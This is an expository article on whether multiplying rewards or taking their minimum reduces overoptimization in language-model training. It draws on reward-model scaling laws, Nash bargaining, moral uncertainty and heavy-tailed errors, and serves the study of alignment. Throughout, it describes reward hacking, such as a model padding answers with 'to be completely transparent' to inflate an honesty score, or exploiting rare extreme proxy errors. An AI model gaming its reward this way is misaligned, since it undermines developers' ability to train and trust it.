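# Whether multiplying rewards, or taking their minimum, reduces overoptimization

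## Combining imperfect rewards and measuring overoptimization

In reinforcement learning, a program scores an AI system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for much of what people want from a language model, such as helpfulness or sound judgement, so developers use a measurable proxy reward in place of the true reward, which is what they really want. The two usually agree on ordinary outputs but disagree on some unusual ones, and strong optimization tends to find the unusual ones. Developers who have several proxies must combine them into a single number. They can add them, multiply them or take the lowest, and the choice affects how much an error in one proxy can distort training.

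A common proxy is the score from a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. In the usual method, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect human preferences, train the reward model on them, then optimize the language model against its scores. The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the penalized reward for answer a to question q as R(q, a) − β log[π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)], where π and π₀ are the probabilities of that answer under the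 trained and the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

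### A gold model in place of the human

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy reward so far that the true reward levels off or falls. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the system exploits a specific flaw in the proxy. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because some quirk of the reward model favours them. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model really has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward.

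Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had hardly measured it, because measuring it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

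The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial gain and β is how fast the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value of d, α/β. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand samples. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to that point, then tested it with 60,000 samples, a KL distance of about 10, and found that it still held.

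Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty, though popular, did not change the gold score at any given KL distance, so in this setup it behaved like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but it is one reason to try to improve the reward itself.

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, with the true reward and the error both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for positive errors, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy. Each extra point of proxy reward still brings on average Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)) points of true reward, which is always more than zero, so this kind of noise does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy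 was trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A decline in the true reward is common but not inevitable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in many small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The gold-model setup also omits the gap between labels and intentions, because it treats the labels as the truth. Real people sometimes prefer a response that only looks good. Gao, posting on a forum as leogao, wrote that this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do.

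### The combination rules

A combination rule is a function that turns k component rewards, r₁ to rₖ, into one number. Each component reward is between 0 and 1. The table shows the main rules applied to two responses. Response A has component rewards of 0.99 and 0.45, and response B has 0.70 for both.

| Rule | Formula | A (0.99, 0.45) | B (0.70, 0.70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | r₁ + … + rₖ | 1.44 | 1.40 |
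| Arithmetic mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Product | r₁ × … × rₖ | 0.446 | 0.490 |
| Geometric mean | (r₁ × … × rₖ)^(1/k) | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Minimum | lowest of r₁, …, rₖ | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | mean − λ × variance | 0.684 | 0.700 |

The sum picks A, because the 0.99 makes up for the 0.45. The product and the minimum pick B. The uncertainty-weighted rule also picks B at λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n, but it would pick A with λ below about 0.27. In practice, each component of the sum usually has its own weight. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fixed weighted sum as the common way to combine rewards of different kinds.

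For scores between 0 and 1 the results always come out in the same order:

product ≤ minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean

The product is the lowest score, m, multiplied by numbers no greater than 1, so it cannot exceed m. Every score is at least m, so the product of k scores is at least m to the power k, and its k-th root, the geometric mean, is at least m. The geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean by a classical inequality. For two scores a and b, this follows from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

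This ordering concerns the size of the numbers and does not make the product the strictest rule. Between a response scoring (0.60, 0.95) and one scoring (0.65, 0.65), the minimum ranks the even response higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The product ranks the uneven one higher, 0.57 to 0.42, because a high score can still make up for a low one, though at a worse rate than under a sum. For Response A, adding 0.01 to the weak score raises the product by 0.0099, while adding 0.01 to the strong score raises it by 0.0045. Either change adds 0.01 to the sum. Under the minimum, improving the weak score adds 0.01 and improving the strong score adds nothing.

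The geometric mean is a root of the product, so both rank any set of responses identically, and best-of-n picks the same response with either. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose GRPO samples three responses whose pairs of scores are (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (1.0, 1.0). With the geometric mean, the rewards are evenly spaced and the middle response gets an advantage of zero after GRPO's normalization, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. With the product, the rewards are 0.04, 0.36 and 1.0, and the middle response gets an advantage of about −0.27, so training discourages it. The geometric mean also keeps the original scale. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make videos, uses it to combine three dimensions of quality; three scores of 0.8 give 0.8, where the product would give 0.51.

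Multiplying rewards requires scores with a meaningful zero, which adding them does not. Gao and colleagues note that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, since adding a constant to all of them leaves its predictions about human preferences unchanged. A sum ranks responses the same way after such a shift, but a product may not. With raw scores, a response rated −2 and −3 has a product of 6 and beats one rated 1 and 2, which has a product of 2, even though both of its scores are lower. Taking the minimum works with negative scores, but the rewards need a common scale, or the one with the lowest range will nearly always determine the result. People who use these rules therefore convert the scores first. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for training language models to design molecules, passes each property score through an S-shaped curve onto a scale from 0 to 1. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system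 for ranking lists of items, rescales each objective within the group of sampled lists. It then applies a small positive floor before taking a weighted geometric mean, so that a single zero does not make the whole result zero. Zhang and colleagues set their floor at 0.05. Such choices are part of the rule because they change the result. For example, a response scoring (1, 0) gets a geometric mean of 0 without a floor and 0.22 with a floor of 0.05.

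When every component is a pass-or-fail check worth 1 or 0, the product, the minimum and the geometric mean all equal 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise, while the arithmetic mean is the share of checks passed. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that if no response in a GRPO group passes every check, the all-pass reward gives them all 0, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

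### Estimates of one goal and measures of several

The formulas above say nothing about where the component rewards come from, and that matters a great deal for what a low score means.

Sometimes the components are an ensemble of reward models trained to estimate the same goal. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the response's one true quality, plus an offset for that judge and prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. Disagreement is then evidence of a mistake. If two properly calibrated judges score the same response 0.99 and 0.45, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to be wary of the response. The uncertainty-weighted rule is based on this reasoning, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial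 Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) likewise describes the variance across reward models as a measure of uncertainty in the reward. For the minimum, called worst-case optimization in this setting, Coste and colleagues argue that if at least one member does not overrate a response, the lowest score does not overrate it either. The mean can still overrate it, though the minimum may reduce performance somewhat because it is so conservative.

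Combining scores does not remove errors that all the members of an ensemble share. If every member overrates long answers, the mean, the product and the minimum all rise with length, and the members still agree with one another. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot expose such an error, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside check on quality. In the discussion under the 2022 post, Gao (posting as leogao) was asked whether ten small reward models would beat one ten times the size. Gao guessed that naive ensembling would do much worse, but admitted to having run few such experiments. Later researchers tested ensembles directly and got more favourable results.

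In other cases the components measure different goals. A developer may want a mathematical answer to be both correct and short, or a program to pass its tests and run fast. Scores of 0.99 for correctness and 0.45 for brevity may then accurately describe a correct but rather long answer, and subtracting the variance would penalize the answer merely because its scores differ. The developer has to decide how much correctness to give up for brevity, and any combination rule sets that tradeoff, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

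*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) considers training that maximizes f(R₁, …, R_K), where f is the combination rule. The true reward is a different function f* of the same components, and it is not available during training. The paper defines multi-reward hacking as the case where the best behaviour under f is worse under f* than some alternative. This can happen even if every component is a legitimate measure of its own goal. For example, an equal-weight sum of pass-or-fail scores for correctness and brevity gives a short wrong answer the same credit as a long right one. Multiplying the scores removes the credit for the short wrong answer, but also for the long right one.

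Real training runs often include both kinds of component, such as three reward models for helpfulness and a length limit, and developers can combine them using more than one rule.

Researchers disagree about whether multiplying rewards or taking their minimum reduces overoptimization. Supporters argue that exploiting one component is not enough to earn a high reward, because the others must also score the output highly. Critics respond that the lowest score dominates under these rules, and that a score can be low because the component is noisy, badly scaled or hard to satisfy. They argue that training may then replace one distortion with another by optimizing mainly for the least reliable component.

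## The philosophical case for a product when several values are at stake

Even if every component reward perfectly measured something people value, maximizing their sum could still lead a strong optimizer to a bad outcome. Suppose there are 10 units each of two values, and the optimizer can always swap one unit of the first for 1.1 units of the second. Every swap raises the sum, which climbs from 20 to 21 by the time the first value is gone. The product starts at 100, peaks after about half a unit has been swapped, and falls to 0 when the first value runs out.

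In *When Goodharting is optimal* ("Goodharting" is another word for overoptimization), Armstrong (2019) gives the intuition behind preferring the product. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both. More generally, if two small changes to the world cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will usually leave the world much worse.

### Bargaining without a common unit

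The product comes from economics. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which agreement two people should reach when they could cooperate in several ways. Each person has a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes that the person prefers. Preferences alone do not determine the function's zero or unit, so Nash set the zero at the outcome without cooperation and left the unit arbitrary. He then set three conditions. No other agreement may be better for both people. If their situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And removing options they did not choose must not change their choice. Only maximizing the product of the two gains meets all three conditions.

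In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods. The table compares Nash's solution, in the second row, with two other trades.

| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| book | pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 | 5 |
| book, whip, ball, bat, box | pen, toy, knife | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 | 6 |

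The first trade has the highest sum but leaves Jack no better off. The third has the highest minimum, but it gives Bill 4 fewer units than Nash's trade and Jack only one more. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten doesn't change what Jack wants. It makes every product ten times larger, so Nash's trade still has the highest product. But the trade with the highest sum is now one in which Bill hands over all five goods and ends up worse off than with no trade. The trade with the highest minimum also changes, to one that gives Jack only 2 of the original units and Bill 16.

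Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, groups Nash's product with other methods that tend to maximize a weighted geometric mean of something that matters. One of these is Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, because log(r₁r₂) = log r₁ + log r₂. Raising a reward from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, and the penalty grows without limit as a reward approaches zero.

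One post in the series, Garrabrant's *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), uses two Sesame Street characters to show how much the sum and the minimum depend on units. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, so maximizing the sum of everyone's utility means giving him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a bazillionth of a unit, so maximizing the minimum means devoting nearly everything to him. A reward with a huge range can dominate a sum as Cookie Monster does. When rewards are multiplied together, scaling one of them by a positive constant doesn't change which response has the highest product. It doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the constant.

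Garrabrant also proves that maximizing the product, the average or the minimum can select the same option. Suppose everyone can get positive utility at once, and random mixtures of options are allowed. We can then rescale each person's utility so that the option with the highest product gives everyone exactly 1. If another option had an average above 1, moving a small step towards it would raise the average logarithm of utility, and so the product, which is already at its maximum. The option with the highest product therefore has the highest average too. It also has the highest minimum, because a minimum above 1 would mean an average above 1. So maximizing the product amounts to maximizing the sum or the minimum in particular units, which the options determine.

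### The zero point

Which option has the highest product depends on where each value's zero is set, but not on its units. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later explanation of Garrabrant's posts, gives the example of one person paid in dollars and another in yen. It points out that finding the option with the highest product of dollars and yen requires no exchange rate, and that zero means the same thing in both currencies. Utilities have no shared zero, so Nash bargaining measures each person's gain over what they would get alone and discards any option that leaves someone worse off.

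The allocation that maximizes a product of values depends on where each value's zero point is set. Suppose a fixed budget produces two values in proportion to the share each receives, x and 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is highest at an even split. If the first value is effectively lost once its share falls to 0.4, the quantity to maximize becomes (x − 0.4)(1 − x), and the best split gives 70% to the first value and 30% to the second.

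Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, met this difficulty in applying Nash's product to a person unsure which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of the bargainers, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of its probability. But moral theories have no obvious outcome "without cooperation" to serve as the zero for measuring gains. The zero could be the worst available outcome under each theory, the expected result of picking a theory at random and following it, or the result of doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely convincing choice, and under some choices a theory with a probability of 1% can determine the outcome.

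Developers also have to choose where to set zero for each reward. If they rescale a reward so that the worst response in each batch gets 0, that response's product is also 0, as if it lacked the value entirely, even when every response in the batch was good.

### When an extreme is correct

Armstrong thinks it is sometimes acceptable to sacrifice one candidate value. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. One possible reward gives 1 for each turn on the left, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and cannot learn more. To maximize its expected reward, it should go left and stay there forever.

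Armstrong defends this policy, although it seems wrong for such a small difference in probability to settle everything. He argues that even someone who cares only about the right square should accept the policy before learning which reward is more likely, because moving back and forth would waste turns on the square in between.

The result depends on linear returns, meaning that the thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as the first. Armstrong then makes the reward for each further turn shrink slowly, to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns on that square. With some discounting of the future, the best policy now keeps returning to both squares, as long as neither probability is zero.

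In the budget example, the best split depends on the shape of the returns. Let p be the probability that the first value is the right one, and x its share of the budget. With linear returns, the expected value is px + (1 − p)(1 − x), which rises with x whenever p is above one half, so the first value gets everything. With logarithmic returns, the expected value is p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x). Setting its derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same split for a donor torn between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. The table adds the minimum and square-root returns, which diminish more gently than logarithmic returns.

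| Probability of the first value | Linear | Square root | Logarithm (weighted product) | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1% | 100% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 69.2% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 50% |

Each entry is the first value's share of the budget. Under the minimum, this share is the same whatever the probabilities are, but it depends on the units. If the first value were ten times easier to produce, its share would be only 9% under the minimum and would not change under the logarithm.

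Armstrong recommends building diminishing returns into each reward and then taking the probability-weighted sum. Multiplying the rewards does this with one particular curve, the logarithm. Researchers have since tested the logarithm on language models, combined with an S-shaped transformation of the scores. Armstrong's argument gives no reason to prefer the logarithm over other curves with diminishing returns. If a reward already levels off at high scores, multiplying makes its returns diminish a second time.

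Maximizing a sum can also favor a compromise. Armstrong adds a square that pays 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. Its expected reward is 0.6002, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise even with linear returns. A sum is most likely to sacrifice one of the values when no good compromise exists.

### Objections to Nash's product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a weighted sum, with the theories' scales suitably matched. One reason is that Nash's product multiplies expected utilities, so tossing a fair coin and giving the whole budget to the winner scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as splitting the budget evenly. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

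Reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem, because developers multiply each response's scores before averaging over responses. Either result of the coin toss has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, so the average is 0, while the even split still gets 0.25. But averaging the products can reward unreliability. Suppose half of one model's responses score (1, 1) and the other half score (0, 0), while another model always scores (0.6, 0.6). The first model has a higher average product, 0.5 compared with 0.36, although the second has a higher average score on both values. If developers instead average the geometric mean of each response's scores, the first model gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.6. So the bargaining argument does not automatically justify using the raw product as a training reward.

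Their other main objection is that the product's answer depends on how many choices a person considers together. In one example, someone must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also where to send a donation. The donation matters far more under one moral theory, and the killing matters far more under the other. If the person considers both choices together, maximizing the product means following each theory on the choice that matters more under it. If the person considers them one at a time, it means tossing a coin for each. Developers similarly have to decide whether to multiply scores for each reply or for a whole conversation.

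### Values missing from the proxy

A product can protect only the values included in it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about and limited resources for producing them. The proxy reward lists only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the proxy always rises when a listed attribute rises, and optimization settles on a final state, then every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could raise the proxy by reducing an unlisted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a listed one, so optimization would not have finished.

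The theorem covers products as long as the listed values stay above zero. It does not directly cover the minimum, because raising only the higher of two values leaves the minimum unchanged. But the conclusion still holds for the minimum, because the optimizer can raise it by spreading the freed resources over all the listed attributes.

In their example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and true utility is the sum of the attributes. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the sum, the product or the minimum of those two gives the same result, with each of them at about 7.07 and diversity and well-being at zero. True utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four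 were at 5. If true utility were the product of all four, it would be zero.

Leaving a value out is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that even the lowest level of an unlisted attribute might be tolerable. The loss can be arbitrarily large if unlisted attributes can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns contribute to the second condition, because each further gain in a listed attribute is worth less relative to the losses it causes elsewhere. Diminishing returns therefore make a product attractive, but they also make it dangerous to leave a value out of that product.

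Armstrong's argument has the same limit, because it assumes that the right reward is among the candidates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding unlisted attributes constant, or updating the proxy regularly as priorities change, neither of which depends on how the rewards are combined.

### A value and its measure

The philosophical argument is about values themselves, but a training run multiplies measurements of them. Suppose a helpful but not very honest response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for honesty. Raising the honesty score increases the product more than raising the helpfulness score by the same amount, so training pushes harder on honesty. If the honesty score is accurate, this protects the neglected value, as the philosophical argument says a product should.

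Suppose the honesty reward model overrates answers full of phrases such as "to be completely transparent". Adding them might raise a response's honesty score from 0.3 to 0.9 without making it any more honest. If its helpfulness score is 0.9, the product would triple, from 0.27 to 0.81, while the sum would rise by half, from 1.2 to 1.8. A trick that instead raised the helpfulness score from 0.9 to 1 would raise the product only from 0.27 to 0.30. Compared with a sum, a product therefore increases the gain from exploiting a low measure and reduces the gain from exploiting a high one. Which effect matters more depends on where the errors are and how selection affects them.

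## What selection does to errors under a sum, a product and a minimum

Selection turns up errors too rare to notice in ordinary use. Suppose three reward models each overrate a bad response 1% of the time, independently of one another, and a best-of-n search goes through 10,000 bad candidates. If one overrated score is enough to lift a bad response's sum above that of a good one, each bad candidate has a probability of 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%, of outscoring the good response, and about 297 of them will.

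The minimum can't be higher than any of the three scores, so a bad response passes only if every model overrates it. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the expected number of bad candidates that pass is 0.01.

Most of this protection depends on the models' errors being independent. Suppose a tenth of each model's errors come from a shared flaw, so that all the models overrate the same 0.1% of bad responses. The minimum then lets through about 10 of the 10,000 bad responses. The table gives the expected number for ensembles of different sizes.

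| Models | Sum, independent errors | Minimum, independent errors | Minimum, 0.1% shared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 199 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 297 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 490 | 0.000001 | 10.0 |

With the shared error, adding a second model removes most of the bad candidates, and adding more has almost no further effect. Experiments on real ensembles have found shared errors of this kind.

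The figures for the sum assume that one error can outweigh two correct scores, which depends on how large an error can be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a good response gets 0.7 from every model. A bad one gets 0.2 from each model that scores it correctly and 1 from each that overrates it. Its sum is 1.4 with one error and 2.2 with two, against 2.1 for the good response, so it needs at least two errors to win. Limiting the scores therefore cuts the number of candidates that pass under the sum from 297 to about 3 of the 10,000, if errors are independent. Under the product, a bad response with two errors scores 0.2, against 0.343 for the good one, so it wins only if all three models err, as under the minimum.

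The argument is weaker when the components measure different goals. A dishonest response that really is helpful and brief gets a high minimum if the honesty reward alone wrongly scores it high. If that reward errs on 1% of such responses, the minimum lets through 100 of 10,000, however accurate the other two rewards are. Under a sum, such a response might win even if no reward errs.

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a small comparison that fits the argument. It trained agents on recorded data, using four learned models to predict rewards, and let the user choose how far the agent should depart from the recorded behaviour to seek higher predicted reward. Performance fell when the largest departures were allowed. In two of the data settings it fell more steeply with the mean of the four predictions than with their minimum, and a single model did worse still.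 Taking the minimum reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The minimum can also reject a good response because of one model's mistake, which the count of bad candidates leaves out.

### Products of bounded and unbounded scores

A product penalizes low scores, but it limits the effect of an inflated score only if scores have an upper limit. A response scoring (100, 0.5, 0.5) has a product of 25, while one scoring (2, 2, 2) has a product of 8, so the first wins under the product despite its two low scores. Under the minimum, the second wins, 2 to 0.5. Capping every score at 2 lowers the first response's product to 0.5, so the second then wins under the product too.

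A product of scores between 0 and 1 never exceeds the lowest score, so a product above 0.7 guarantees that every score is above 0.7, as a minimum above 0.7 does. Inflating a score can at most remove that score's own reduction of the product. For example, raising a score from 0.5 to 1 doubles the product, but that score can't increase it any further.

The raw scores of reward models have no such limit. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trains its models with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard choice for learning from pairs of responses. The loss is −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where R⁺ is the score of the preferred response, R⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model's estimated probability that people prefer one response to another is therefore σ of the difference in their scores. A probability of σ(x) equals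 odds of eˣ to 1, so a difference in raw scores is the logarithm of the odds, and adding the raw scores of several models multiplies their odds.

A developer who adds raw scores is therefore already multiplying values on a scale with no upper limit. To see the effect, we can treat the scores in the example above as the odds that people prefer each response to a fixed reference response.

| Combined quantity | Odds of 100, 0.5 and 0.5 | Odds of 2, 2 and 2 |
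| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of raw scores | 3.22 | 2.08 |
| Product of odds | 25 | 8 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Lowest probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first two rows apply the same rule, since 3.22 is the logarithm of 25, and the uneven response scores higher in both. On the probability scale, the even response scores higher whether the developer adds or multiplies. In this example, the scale's upper limit matters more than the multiplication.

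A product of probabilities ranks responses by the sum of log σ(x), where x is a raw score. log σ(x) is nearly proportional to x when x is very low and nearly flat when x is high. Raising a raw score by 1 always adds 1 to a sum of raw scores, but it adds 0.92 to log σ(x) when the score rises from −3 to −2 and only 0.08 when it rises from 2 to 3.

Training with a KL penalty also multiplies the effects of component rewards, even when the rewards are summed. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the model that best trades off reward R against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If R is the sum of two component rewards, this factor splits into exp(r₁/β) × exp(r₂/β). With β = 0.1, overrating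 a response by one point in one component multiplies its probability, relative to other responses, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### Errors with heavy tails

An upper limit matters most when a reward occasionally contains an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A power law such as 1/x² has a heavy tail, while the normal distribution has a light one.

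Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL distance. If the true reward has a light tail, such a model's average true reward is almost the same as the starting model's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It happens when the model gives a few responses with extremely high proxy reward slightly more often and otherwise responds almost exactly as the starting model does.

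For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A model that produces them in 1% of its responses adds at least 10 points to its average reward at a KL distance of about 0.08, compared with about 6 for best-of-n with a thousand samples. A model that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, at a distance of about 0.00015. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL distance of about 5,000.

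Something similar happens without a KL penalty if a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger conditions, the average true reward of the remaining responses falls back to its level before selection when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward. When the error is independent but light-tailed, the average true reward keeps rising, as long as the true reward has no upper limit.

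Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (2022), illustrate the difference between light and heavy tails with a class of students. If the students' heights add up to a surprisingly large total, many of them are probably a little taller than average. If their Twitter follower counts add up to a surprisingly large total, the class probably includes one celebrity. Likewise, a very high proxy reward tends to come from both quality and error when both have light tails, but almost entirely from error when only the error has a heavy tail.

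These theorems show what a trained model could do, but training may not produce such a model. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the reward models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of about 13.

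Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimization if their size depends on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large normal errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, almost all the responses above a high enough threshold are middling, because their errors produce high scores more often than real quality does. The true reward therefore stops improving. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

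A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, which is an argument for putting scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them. But the true reward may have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer squeezes profits into a fixed range, so that the reward no longer distinguishes a large loss from a ruinous one.

### How combining scores changes the tail

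Suppose three reward models give a bad response independent positive scores, each of which exceeds x with probability x^(−α). The minimum exceeds x only if all three scores do, which has probability (x^(−α))³ = x^(−3α). The exponent is three times as large, so extreme values are much rarer. For large x, Jessen and Mikosch (2006), in *Regularly Varying Functions*, give the probability of exceeding x as about 3x^(−α) for the sum and (α²/2)(log x)² x^(−α) for the product, so both keep the exponent of a single score.

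The product keeps the exponent because one very large score is enough to make the product very large. If the other two scores have ordinary values, the product exceeds x whenever that score exceeds x divided by a constant. The logarithms come from cases where two or three moderately large scores multiply to a very large number. The table uses α = 2 and scores that are always at least 1.

| Quantity | Probability of exceeding x | Probability of exceeding 100 |
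| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | x⁻² | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sum of three | about 3x⁻² | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Product of three | (1 + 2 log x + 2(log x)²) x⁻² | about 53 in 10,000 |
| Minimum of three | x⁻⁶ | 1 in a trillion |

How the product compares with the others depends partly on units. The geometric mean of the three scores exceeds 100 only when their product exceeds a million, which happens about 4 times in 10 billion. That makes the geometric mean safer than the raw product when training averages the rewards. But the two rank responses identically, so they share a weakness in best-of-n. Both rank scores of (1,000,001, 1, 1) above (100, 100, 100), while the minimum ranks them below.

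The minimum's tail is lighter but still heavy. *Closure properties in positively decreasing and related distributions under dependence* (Konstantinides, Passalidis and Porichis, 2024) proves more generally that if two independent variables are long-tailed, so is their minimum. Long-tailed distributions are a large class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes power laws. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues therefore still applies to the minimum. In the example above, a KL distance of about 0.08 was enough to produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses. Getting the minimum of three such errors above 1,000 equally often takes about 0.36, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model gives only a little more protection. In practice, the minimum's main advantage is that training would first have to find responses that the starting model produces once in 10¹⁸ samples.

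A minimum has a light tail if at least one of its components does. Nair and colleagues give the example of two independent variables, one with a power-law tail and one with an exponential tail, whose minimum has a light tail. If a component has an upper limit, the minimum can't exceed that limit. Adding such a component to a sum leaves the heavy tail of the others in place, and so does multiplying by it, unless it is usually zero when the other scores are inflated.

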